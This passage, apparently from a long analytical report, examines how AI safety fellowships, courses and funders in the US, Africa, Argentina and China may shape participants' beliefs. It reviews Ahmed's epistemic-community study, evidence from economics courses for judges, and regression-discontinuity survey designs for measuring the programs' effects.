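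The first site is online community-building, through career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours, for example, directs people to problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and lists jobs for each. On the forums, people post research without peer review and others quickly build on it. The second site is forecasting. A prediction that AGI is five years away makes changing careers feel urgent and makes it seem that there is no time for slow review. The third site is research papers, where the community turns a moral concern into technical problems such as alignment. The fourth is prize competitions. Whoever offers the prize chooses the question, so even entrants who doubt that it matters have to work on it for weeks.

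These activities reinforce one another. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the community's forums, takes a job building language models and then realizes that the same community is influencing governments. The student is a plausible composite rather than someone the researchers followed.

Courses and fellowships aren't among the four sites, though career advice leads people to them. They were much smaller when the research began. Ahmed has since described campus groups, fellowships and bootcamps as parts of the same network, in an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink titled *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*.

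### How the study was done

The paper describes itself as an initial landscape of the community, based on an analysis of the four sites. A notice from Princeton CITP, where Ahmed then worked, lists a separate project on how alignment researchers do their jobs. Ahmed told Overthink that the team started with the FTX fund's grants and looked early on at 80,000 Hours.

This kind of material is good evidence of how a community presents itself and recruits, but much weaker evidence of what its members privately believe. It can't show whether newcomers already agreed when they joined or changed their minds afterward.

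The paper also had fairly sympathetic reviewers. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society edited the special issue it appeared in, which collected work about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. Contributors reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative or too quick to generalize about people, which the editors took as pressure not to criticize the field. The editors may have been right, but critics who review one another's work run some of the same risk as safety researchers who build on one another's forum posts.

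### How united the community is

The paper defines an epistemic community by its shared values and its methods of producing knowledge. Haas's definition requires more, including agreement on causes and a common policy project. Ahmed gave reason to doubt that such a project exists, telling Overthink that the community is very divided about regulation and that some members want to stop AI development until proper safeguards exist. The safety field probably fits the paper's definition, but it is much less clear that it fits Haas's.

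Members also vary more than the phrase "epistemic community" suggests. Most of the people Ahmed has interviewed are "very earnest", and not all of them are effective altruists or longtermists. Ahmed has met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who say they don't really identify with the movement and just like the community. Others want somewhere to discuss these risks without stigma. Some computer science professors took FTX money to get a term off teaching and didn't ask what the donor hoped to achieve.

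These motives complicate the idea that programs spread a conception of AI safety by persuading people. Someone can go to the events and take the grant without adopting the outlook. Friendship could produce a retention effect if people who share the outlook make friends more easily and so stay longer, or it could weaken one by keeping doubters around for the company.

The study doesn't compare AI safety with other fields, so it can't show which of these practices are unusual. To describe one community in depth, it sets aside the AI ethics community, which has its own conferences, donors and favorite books. Ahmed doesn't think the safety community distorts the role of think tanks, charities and polling organizations, and told Overthink that it uses them as other groups always have.

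The field has also changed since the research began. If the estimates of about 400 people in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025 are roughly comparable, more than half of the people in the field in 2025 had joined in the previous two years or so. The newcomers may have read different books and have weaker ties to effective altruism. Or existing members may have chosen newcomers who resembled them, as the MATS admissions data give reason to suspect.

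### The follow-up research

Ahmed's second project should provide more detail about individuals. TU Delft's *Destabilize AI Seminar* (2025) describes it as an interview study of alignment researchers at companies, universities and nonprofits around the world, covering their daily work, difficulties and results. It was still in progress in October 2025. The announcement of a talk that May, Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), advertised preliminary findings but did not describe them. Until the full study appears, Ahmed's comments about interviewees are best treated as anecdotes, because there is no count of how many people said the same thing.

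People in the field have also interviewed one another. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the safety research organization FAR.AI, an interviewer asked 17 researchers a standard list of questions. It begins with whether there will be a human-level AI and what the first one will probably look like. Ahmed's team asked what people do all day and how they know they are making progress. A researcher could answer the first set of questions confidently and the second very hesitantly, so neither set alone would give a fair picture of the field.

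In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a paper from a related project, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. Many use people's preferences as a substitute, for instance by asking which of two answers somebody likes better. The team added a question about whether each paper defined values only after noticing how few did.

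The way the team chose its papers may partly explain the finding about preferences. The team collected 576 papers that cited four influential works, then kept the 94 that dealt seriously with values. At least three of the four works are about training models on human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them would naturally discuss preferences a lot. The selection method explains the missing definitions less easily. They also fit the 2024 paper's criticism that the community's proposals have "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions".

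### Replies to the study

The people the study describes have offered little detailed rebuttal. When somebody shared its introduction on a forum many of them use, the few comments were about how hard it was to read.

The most direct disagreement is over influence. Ahmed thinks a fairly niche set of ideas has come to dominate policymakers' thinking, and Metcalf told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. As with Horizon's placements, the spending alone doesn't show that any policy changed. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, accepts that the community exists but is less sure what it has achieved. Frazier was writing just after a group of US senators had published a roadmap for AI policy, which included a section on guarding against risks but made headlines for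 its emphasis on innovation. A year later, the US government removed the word "safety" from its institute's name, which gives some support to Frazier's caution.

Ahmed also says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the safety field, which could lead readers to mistake their views for a consensus. That is a reasonable worry, but it isn't evidence that the lists are wrong, because they rank influence and a small group can be very influential.

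Another possible reply is that the fear is older than the community. Wang, drawing on Ahmed's study, traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that efficient machines might come to dominate people. Effective altruism began half a century later. The money and the forums can help explain why so many people now work on the problem, but the fear didn't start with them, and their role in spreading it isn't evidence for or against Wiener's warning.

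*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that alignment research needs stricter standards because the possible harm is so great. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed the limits of their results. Navaie coded the papers alone and included no mainstream AI papers for comparison. The sample is also so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Even so, the paper suggests that people who accept the catastrophic-risk framing can share part of Ahmed's concern about how the field produces knowledge.

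Ahmed isn't wholly dismissive. Ahmed agreed with a friend who moves between believers and sceptics that things could get strange very soon, and that the community's work shouldn't all be thrown out. Ahmed told Overthink that a technique for marking text as machine-written would be valuable, and wondered only why such ordinary engineering needed a story about saving the world.

### Feeling out of place

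Employment figures rarely show why some people never feel at home in a research community. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe feeling alienated as graduate students in computational AI research at Cornell and Stanford. Over six months, they recorded 16 hours of conversation about their experiences. They each looked for themes in the notes separately, then agreed on three short narratives, told in a collective voice. This method is called collaborative autoethnography.

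In the first narrative, students in an introductory data science course had to build a model of insurance risk from medical records. One step was to delete people whose data were far from the average. According to the assignment, keeping them would make the model worse. The three students recognized that people like themselves were among those deleted. The class discussed the people removed and whether the model might harm them, but everyone then continued with the "cleaned" data, and the automatic grader gave them no way to object. In the final project, students earned credit through a leaderboard based on how well their models performed.

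If Kuhn was right about exercises, this one was more likely to stay with students than the discussion question. Students practiced removing unusual cases and got marks for it, but had only a few minutes to discuss the ethical problem. Raman and colleagues say they put their doubts aside at the time because the course kept them busy and they assumed their professors had thought the matter through.

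But the exercise persuaded them only temporarily. When they had more time, they rejected what they thought it had taught and looked for other approaches in law, disability justice and health policy. The same assignment could have opposite effects on two students, depending partly on whether they could see themselves in the rows they were deleting. A survey that reported only the average change in opinion would not show this difference.

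The account has limits. It comes from three people at wealthy American universities, covers computational AI research in general, and doesn't include the professors' explanation of the assignment. It is written in a collective voice, so it is hard to tell which of the three experienced what. All three were still doing AI research when they wrote it, and someone who felt the same way but left after the first course would have had less reason to write a paper about it.

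Accounts from ethics programs are more cheerful. Nancy Muriithi was the Kenyan member of a group of 15 that the ethics organization Globethics chose from around the world for its AI Ethics Fellowship. Muriithi's lasting impression of a week of meetings in Geneva, described in *The Future of AI Is Being Written. Is Africa Holding the Pen?* (2026), was that the biggest conversation "wasn't really about artificial intelligence. It was about us." Muriithi valued the chance to bring African perspectives to the discussion. Globethics hosts the essay on its own site, so a harsh review was unlikely. Still, the essay shows that one participant thought the purpose of a good fellowship was for participants to be heard, which none of the reading lists or job surveys measure.

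### ILINA in Kenya

Local organizers decide how much of an imported course to keep. ILINA, a research program in Kenya, is a useful example because its early aims, later questions and some of its fellows' work are public. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is a doctoral student at Cambridge. LawAI's page *Cecil Abungu* lists research on legal liability for highly capable AI, what countries in the Global South can do about catastrophic risk, and algorithmic discrimination.

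ILINA began with ideas close to its funder's. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organize a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for undergraduates across English-speaking Africa. ILINA (2024) advertised its third year as covering animal welfare and catastrophic risks, especially from AI and biology. That combination would look odd to anyone who didn't know effective altruism. The advertisement said the seminar would introduce undergraduates to "new ways of thinking", an unusually open statement of the program's intended effect. Fellows got $3,500 and a mentor, and spent at least 20 hours a week on a project for about three months.

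The AI governance questions that ILINA offered its 2025 fellows still rely on material from abroad. The document links to a 2018 article on the American news site Vox as an introduction to the risks, and the first of its six items is any idea from a list by the governance researcher Markus Anderljung. Other items include preventing large biological attacks and using existing law to avert catastrophe. Two are about the Global South: how its governments could become more concerned about existential risk, and what levers its governments and people have for steering AI development towards safety.

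The syllabus of ILINA's fourth seminar also opens with catastrophic risk. Across all the topics, participants consider what fairness requires in AI safety and what part geopolitics plays. So ILINA has mostly kept the catastrophic-risk framing but asks what the problem looks like from a country with no leading AI company.

One fellow, ashioyajotham, describes in *Now* (2026) building controls that detect and correct deception inside a model while it runs, and testing whether they still work in Swahili. The same person researches how surveillance tools are used against activists for Amnesty International Kenya, and wonders who gets to decide what "safe" means. The Swahili project could interest people with different conceptions of AI safety, because controls that worked only in English would be a flawed defence against dangerous models and would also leave Swahili speakers with a worse product.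 Another member, Gathoni Ireri, has a psychology degree and works on policies to prevent manipulation by AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*.

Two people can't stand for everyone ILINA has taught, and both may have had these interests before they applied.

ILINA has since asked on Manifund for money to pay its junior fellows $12,000 each, more than three times the 2024 stipend. It said this would be in line with other fellowships on existential risk from AI. The money goes through a fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. ILINA can choose its own fellows in Nairobi, but its main donor and this sponsor are both American and exist partly or wholly to reduce catastrophic risk.

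### Other groups in Africa, Argentina and China

AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation supported the fellowship, and its *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the first round had ten fellows, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and elsewhere. The topic and much of the expertise came from abroad, but the fellowship gets around a practical barrier in the field, which is getting a visa. Its appeal for donors, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, mentions researchers who face restrictive visa requirements. The fellowship would be an alternative for a software engineer in Nairobi who has a MATS offer but no visa. A place costs about $20,500, of which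 a little under half is the stipend.

The same appeal says the program will help shape the African AI safety research agenda and inform the research direction of another body, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. That ambition is awkward because the hub's *About the Hub* says Africans should shape international debates instead of "simply responding to external frameworks". The hub, which the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative leads, concentrates on disinformation and on risks that fall hardest on marginalized groups, such as fake images of women and girls. It uses the word "safety" for problems that elsewhere usually come under ethics. Of the African groups described here, it comes closest to starting from its own framing, although fake images and disinformation are worries in rich countries too.

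How much a foreign-backed fellowship can steer such a hub depends on how much the hub relies on it. If the hub has its own researchers and money, the fellows are just useful colleagues. But if most of the trained people available to the hub come from the fellowship, the fellows' interests could become the hub's agenda, even if nobody on either side intends that.

Smaller groups have less freedom to wait for donors who share all their priorities. AI Safety East Africa relies on volunteers. Its learners have come from seven countries and its facilitators from Kenya, Nigeria and Sudan, but it turned applicants away because it had too few people to teach them. It told potential donors that it might become inactive without funding. The founder of a planned Centre for African AI Risk and Governance wanted a grant to replace income from consulting, and aimed to submit at least two applications for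 $100,000 to $250,000 by the end of 2026. One option for the center's legal home was a sponsor in the United States or Britain.

AI Safety Argentina, whose research scholarships also had Open Philanthropy's support, is in a similar position. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that advises on AI safety and governance, works under quite different conditions. In 2025, it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops advanced models, published a framework for managing the risks of such models. The framework covers misuse and loss of control, so its concerns overlap heavily with those of American and British safety groups, but Concordia can take them to developers and officials in its own country. ILINA has no equivalent developers and officials to persuade at home, which may be why it asks its fellows to look for ways to exert influence.

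### Whose priorities?

Critics of this work say it brings foreign priorities to places with more pressing ones. Ahmed told Hendrix that American ideas will "inevitably cause problems" when people try to graft them onto other places. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* argues that AI brings Africans opportunities and challenges unlike those elsewhere. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* summarizes a panel on what safe AI means for Africa, where participants wanted AI to serve needs such as electricity and connectivity instead of being adopted for its own sake.

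Local organizers have their own reasons for working on catastrophe. ILINA describes its subjects as large, neglected global problems and says it wants talented Africans to work on them. A Kenyan lawyer should be as free as a Californian to study problems beyond their own country. Kenyans also have a self-interested reason to do this work, since a pandemic engineered with the help of an AI model would reach Nairobi even if Kenya had no part in building the model. Concern for distant generations may have African roots too. Cecil Abungu's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists traditional African thought on the long-term future among Abungu's research subjects.

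These reasons appear mostly on recruitment pages and in funding requests. An organizer writing to donors worried about existential risk will naturally put that risk first, but may care just as much about discrimination, on which Abungu has also worked. The critics have a stake too, because they compete for some of the same attention and staff.

Whether foreign priorities displace local ones depends on what would have happened otherwise. The money probably wouldn't have gone to local concerns. Open Philanthropy's grant to Abungu came from its work on catastrophic risks, and without ILINA it would most likely have gone to another catastrophic-risk project, perhaps in Berkeley. Diverting people is a more serious concern, because a country has a limited number of graduates who understand both law and machine learning, and one who spends a year on liability for frontier models isn't spending it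 on the health ministry's chatbot contract. But some of them might otherwise have emigrated or joined a bank, and a lawyer who has learned to question a developer's safety claims would be useful to the ministry later.

ILINA's two questions about the Global South would have very different effects on local priorities. Asking how to make governments more concerned about existential risk assumes that they should be. A fellow who took up that question would look for better ways to persuade them, and might never ask whether a health minister with too few nurses has good reason to worry about something else. The question about levers leaves governments' priorities more open. A government that found it had some influence over AI companies, perhaps by joining with its neighbors to set conditions for selling in their markets, could use it to demand tests for dangerous capabilities, a chatbot that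 works in Swahili, or both.

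## Whether training changes beliefs: experiments and surveys

To learn whether a program changes what people believe about AI, researchers would have to survey participants before and after it, and ask similar people who didn't take part the same questions. Nobody appears to have published such a study of an AI safety course or fellowship. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, ARENA and Horizon. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or anyone else, even on careers, which are much easier to track than beliefs.

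Programs could use rejected applicants as a comparison group to test whether training changes beliefs. These applicants were also interested in the topic, and the programs have their contact details and reviewers' ratings. BlueDot's co-founder Jamie Bernardi was therefore too pessimistic in 2024 when he wrote that people take a course because the topic already interests them, "so you'll never know the counterfactual".

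### What programs have asked their participants

Most courses survey students at the end but not at the beginning. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant on Boaz Barak's course, summarizes answers from 21 of the 69 students. Some said their overall position hadn't changed radically but they felt better informed, and some said the course confirmed an existing interest. ChatGPT wrote most of the summary, so it doesn't include how many students gave each answer. 274 people had filled in the course's interest form, so the organizers could also have surveyed the ones who didn't get in.

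*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) reports on a survey of a 35-student class at a Japanese university. Of the 19 students who answered, 16 felt they had at least somewhat achieved the aims for ethics and safety reasoning. Even if all 35 had answered, the survey wouldn't show much about beliefs, since a student can learn to explain an argument well without accepting it.

One small program did survey applicants it had rejected. Future Academy, a six-month course on effective altruism and threats such as AI and pandemics, finished in April 2023 with 21 fellows. According to Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, 92% of the fellows said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, but so did 71% of the rejected applicants who replied. Only 14 of the 30 people Impact Academy contacted replied, so the 21-point gap could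 easily be chance. The evaluation also reports that three fellows had difficult experiences with an organizer, such as being pushed too hard towards effective altruism, which made them less inclined to engage with the movement.

The most detailed before-and-after figures on beliefs come from a single evening at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put common objections to Soares for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched before-and-after answers from 89 of the roughly 180 people there. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment,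 assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

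The Harvard audience's estimates were already unusually high before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%, about 34 points below the audience's starting point, while the talk added six points. The comparison is loose, because the researchers weren't told to assume unimpeded development and because AI had advanced a great deal in between. Still, given the event's title, it would not be surprising if selection had an effect several times larger than the talk's.

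Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they repeated their questions as soon as the event ended, when people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. One of them also had an interest in defending a book. The result is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views immediately afterward, but it can't show whether the change lasted.

### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

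The closest good evidence on lasting effects comes from American courts. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began inviting federal judges to an intensive two-week course in economics. Business and conservative foundations paid for it, and the judges stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) compared the judges' rulings before and after the course.

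Judges chose whether to attend, and Republican appointees attended a little more often, so Ash and colleagues excluded judges who never attended from their main analysis and compared attendees who went in different years. Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, and from 1977 until the late 1980s applicants outnumbered places, which meant late applicants had to wait for another session. The exact year a judge attended was therefore partly luck. Among attendees, the appointing president's party didn't predict the year of attendance, though the judge's age did.

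In simplified form, their model is:

outcome = judge's usual level + level for that court in that year + γ × (1 if the judge has attended, otherwise 0) + chance

The quantity of interest, γ, is the change after attending. Suppose a judge votes against regulators 40% of the time before the course and 60% after it, while a colleague on the same court, who will attend later, goes from 45% to 49%. This pair would give an estimate of 20 − 4 = 16 points. Comparing judges within the same court and year also helps because courts generally assign cases at random, so colleagues should get a similar mix.

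| Outcome | Change after attending |
|---|---|
| Economic language in written opinions | 0.3 standard deviations in the short run, about 0.5 before 1987, fading later |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | 16 to 17 points |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | 30 points in the short run, 5 in the most cautious estimate |
| Conservative votes in other cases | 2 to 6 points, not clearly different from zero |
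| Prison sentences for convicted defendants | 6 points |

The figure for agencies is large but less secure than it looks. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes on regulation were already moving differently from their colleagues' in the three years before they attended. Ash and colleagues show that this early movement disappears under several reasonable adjustments while the effect remains, but they accept that some judges may have signed up because their views were already changing. The result also depends on weighting each judge equally in each year, regardless of how many cases the judge heard.

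From the most cautious estimate for conservative votes, they calculate a persuasion rate, which is the share of votes the course turned conservative among those that wouldn't have been conservative anyway. Judges voted conservatively in 46% of economic cases before attending, so the rate is 5 ÷ (100 − 46), or about 9%. In the invented fellowship with 57 fellows, 21 arrived without view V and the program persuaded seven of them. At the judges' rate, it would have persuaded two, and the share holding V would have risen from 63% to 67% instead of 75%.

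The course seems to have taught concepts more than methods. Judges began to write more like economists but used no more statistical language than before, and possibly less. They also became harsher in criminal cases, although the curriculum didn't emphasize criminal law. The effect was smaller for drug crimes and could have been due to chance. Milton Friedman, who wanted to legalize drugs, was one of the lecturers. If people apply a way of thinking to cases they didn't study, as Kuhn would have expected, a safety program could change how its graduates approach questions it didn't cover.

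A reading list could also have misrepresented the course's balance. Manne invited liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson as well as conservatives. But George Priest, who regularly taught on the course, recalled that the liberals were confined to topics far from their own and that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous".

### From economists to AI fellows

Ash and colleagues studied people who already held power, while the political scientist Jeffrey Chwieroth studied who gets it. For *Neoliberal Economists and Capital Account Liberalization in Emerging Markets* (2007), Chwieroth recorded where the officials in charge of economic policy had done their graduate training. Governments tended to lift controls on money crossing their borders when economists from free-market departments held the main posts.

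The finding fits Haas's picture of experts who take an outlook into government. But Chwieroth inferred officials' beliefs from where they went to university, and a student who already favors free markets has good reason to choose a free-market department. A president who has decided to lift the controls also has good reason to appoint that student twenty years later. The effects of these choices are hard to separate from any effect of the teaching. Anyone who counts fellowship alumni in government faces the same problem, with far fewer governments to compare.

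The judges' results suggest that a short program can change even people who already have firm views and a profession. They were middle-aged or older, had jobs for life and owed the course's sponsors nothing, yet two weeks still seem to have affected their decisions. Most safety fellowships last much longer, and fellows are younger and less settled. Many also hope the people teaching them will give them a job. Fellows should therefore be easier to influence, but also readier to profess opinions they don't hold, which the judges had little reason to do.

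MATS's admissions process leaves it fewer people to persuade than Manne's course had. Manne took whoever applied first, so his classes included plenty of judges who had never thought like economists, while MATS chooses people who mostly know the arguments about AI risk already. Manne's course changed judges' language more in the early years, when its ideas were still new to them, and Soares similarly changed newcomers' views more than experts'. On this evidence, a beginners' course such as BlueDot's probably changes the minds of a larger share of its participants than MATS does, even though a MATS fellow spends many times as long in the program.

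### Headlines, lessons and ethics classes

Experiments on shorter messages have the advantage of random assignment. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic potential, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

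This counts against a common fear among people with the ethics framing, that talk of extinction makes the public forget discrimination. People can apparently worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but researchers have limited time. A fellow who spends twelve weeks looking for deception in language models may care about biased software as much as ever and do nothing about it. Reading a headline takes a few seconds and brings no mentor, stipend or new friends, so the experiments don't show whether a fellowship narrows what people work on.

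Classroom experiments resemble a reading course more closely. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 philosophy students into two groups. One read an article about the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, and the other did the same with charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. Among students whose campus restaurant receipts the researchers could get, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second.

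A single reading and discussion moved opinion on a disputed moral question by about 14 points among students who hadn't chosen the topic. Schwitzgebel and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the teaching caused the change. The reading argued for one side, as most readings on catastrophe in safety courses do, and the effect might have been smaller if students had also read a good reply.

Reviews of ethics teaching report encouraging results, but mostly for outcomes other than changes in belief. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017) combined 66 studies of ethics courses for scientists and found sizable benefits, which were larger in recent courses than in older ones. Many of those studies tested whether trainees knew the rules of research or could reason through a case. A student may get better at both and still think that dealing with discrimination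 is someone else's responsibility.

Ash and colleagues cite research on a Chinese curriculum reform, introduced in different places at different times, that made students more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. They also cite a study in which utility regulators began setting prices more in line with standard financial theory after taking a finance course. Neither group resembles MATS applicants, though the regulators have something in common with the officials at capacity-building workshops.

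### People who know more about safety worry more

Surveys often find that experts who know more about AI safety are more concerned about it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is part of the central argument in Ngo's curriculum. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

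Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, which assumes that familiarity produces concern. It may do so because the arguments are good and persuade people who learn them. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk, and they learn the vocabulary by reading. A researcher might also join a group where everyone worries, and pick up both the terms and the worry from colleagues without examining either closely. All three explanations would produce the correlation Field found.

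The choice of terms is another difficulty. A question about instrumental convergence partly measures whether someone has read the literature on catastrophe, where the term comes from. If Field had asked about "disparate impact", a legal term for rules that look neutral but hurt one group more than another, the best-informed experts might have been the ones most concerned about discrimination.

General expertise in AI doesn't have the same association. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, 17% of those contacted. Sixty-eight percent wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to get higher priority. Yet the respondents rated aligning AI with human values as less important than the American public did, and gave some of their highest ratings to bias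 in criminal justice, privacy and mass surveillance. They understood the technology far better than the public, but had probably read less about alignment than today's fellows.

Such correlations can depend on who is sampled. Before the Harvard talk, audience members who knew a lot about AI risk gave much the same estimates as those who knew little. This doesn't contradict Field, because people who know nothing about the subject and aren't worried will rarely attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their absence can hide a link between knowledge and worry that exists in the wider population. Data on fellows alone would have the same problem.

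Student surveys are no easier to interpret. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that around half of the students who had taken a class on AI expected it to exceed human abilities at almost all tasks within 30 years. The class may have convinced them, or they may have taken it because they already expected this. Field had the experts rate nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after a reading. A course could have students do the same in its first and last weeks with almost no effort, which would at least show which students had changed their views.

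### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

A fellowship could get much closer to an answer by surveying applicants it has already scored and comparing those just above its admission cutoff with those just below. Teach For America, which places graduates as teachers in poor communities for two years, introduced such a cutoff in 2007. Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, surveyed more than 32,000 applicants from 2007 to 2015 and made this comparison. People who had taught became more likely to think American society unfair and to blame poverty on injustice rather than on poor people's own choices. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, used the same kind of comparison earlier and found that service increased racial tolerance and made people more optimistic about poor children's prospects.

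The method, called regression discontinuity, relies on scores being partly a matter of luck. Someone who scores 6.9 out of 10 is probably much like someone who scores 7.1, but if the cutoff is 7, only the second gets in. Researchers plot beliefs against scores, fit a line on each side of the cutoff and measure the gap between the lines where they reach it. If the fitted shares of people holding a given view are 60% just below the cutoff and 72% just above, the program has raised the share by 12 percentage points.

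Scores for AI safety programs seem to depend a lot on luck. In its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, BlueDot Impact reports that it had rated 20% of its strongest participants as only "neutral" when they applied, close to the 25% for all participants. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who later did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

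The main obstacle is having enough people. The table shows how many completed questionnaires are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, on a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly. It assumes equal numbers on each side and scores spread evenly around the cutoff. Under those conditions, a cutoff study needs about four times as many people as a lottery because it also has to estimate how beliefs vary with the score.

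| Change in share holding a view | Random admission | Cutoff comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 126 | 500 |
| 15 points | 350 | 1,400 |
| 10 points | 785 | 3,140 |

To detect an effect like the one in the meat-ethics class, researchers would need about 1,400 people near the cutoff. MATS's summer 2026 cohort would provide 126, made up of the 63 people on the waiting list and the 63 lowest-ranked fellows who got offers. MATS would therefore need about 11 cohorts of that size, or several programs would have to pool their data. With a single cohort, researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 50 points or more. Teach For America's studies had enough people, with 120,417 finalists reported in the online appendix to *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*

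Researchers would also have to choose the right cutoff. The line between the last offer and the waiting list would be better than MATS's rubric score threshold, which only decides who reaches the last stage, where most people still get no offer. If passing that threshold raised someone's chance of a place by only 10 percentage points, the study would need 100 times as many people as it would if passing guaranteed a place. Each research stream ranks its own applicants, so researchers would have to measure each person's distance from the last offer in their stream.

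Rejected applicants often get similar training later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people, about 26% of applicants, who had applied before. Suppose 95% of accepted applicants attend and 35% of the others get similar training before the survey. The share trained then differs by only 60 percentage points between the groups, so the study needs 2.8 times as many people as it would if everyone accepted and no one rejected were trained. That is almost 3,900 people to detect a 15-point effect. Surveying everyone as soon as the fellowship ends would avoid most of this problem but would not show whether the change lasts.

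Low response rates are a bigger problem for measuring beliefs than for tracking careers, which researchers can often look up online. The rejected applicants who reply may be the ones who still care about AI safety, which would make the comparison group look too much like the fellows and the training effect look too small. Impact Academy found that a $20 gift card helped get replies. Someone outside the program should run the survey and withhold the answers from mentors and funders, because otherwise fellows will have a reason to give the answers expected of them.

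Reviewers who know the cutoff can also spoil the comparison by raising a favored applicant's score above it. An unusual number of applicants just above the cutoff would be a sign of this. A change in what the score means can spoil the comparison as well. BlueDot Impact changed its application form partway through its March 2024 round, so anyone using those ratings would have to analyze the ratings from each form separately.

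The questions should cover more than extinction. Applicants could divide a fixed budget among loss of control, discrimination, exclusion from AI and hostile attacks, then read about the health ministry's chatbot and write down what they would check first. The budget would show what they say matters, and their response to the chatbot case would show what they notice. Kuhn thought these could differ. Applicants should also answer once before the admissions decision, on a form the selectors never see. MATS's risk ranking wouldn't work as a baseline, since applicants filled it in while trying to get a place.

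Even a perfect cutoff study would measure effects only on applicants near the cutoff. The strongest applicants might change less, because they arrive with settled views, or more, because mentors give them more time. A lottery among all the good applicants would cover a wider range and need only a quarter as many people. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen studied a program that mentored African applicants to doctoral programs and admitted some of its high-performing candidates at random. Ryan Kidd of MATS objects that mentors are volunteers who won't work with fellows they didn't choose, and that there may be only a few years until AGI, so a weaker cohort could do real damage. This objection applies less to BlueDot, which has no such mentors and already admits many people it rates as neutral. It could choose among them by lottery for the next course and offer the others a place a few months later.

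## What safety research covers and omits: evidence from publications

If training programs pass on a conception of AI safety, that conception should eventually show in what safety researchers publish. Several teams have counted the field's papers, mostly with the help of language models. Their counts can't separate the effects of who is selected, how they are trained and who stays in the field, but they are the best evidence of what the field as a whole studies and neglects.

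### Safety and ethics papers at ten conferences

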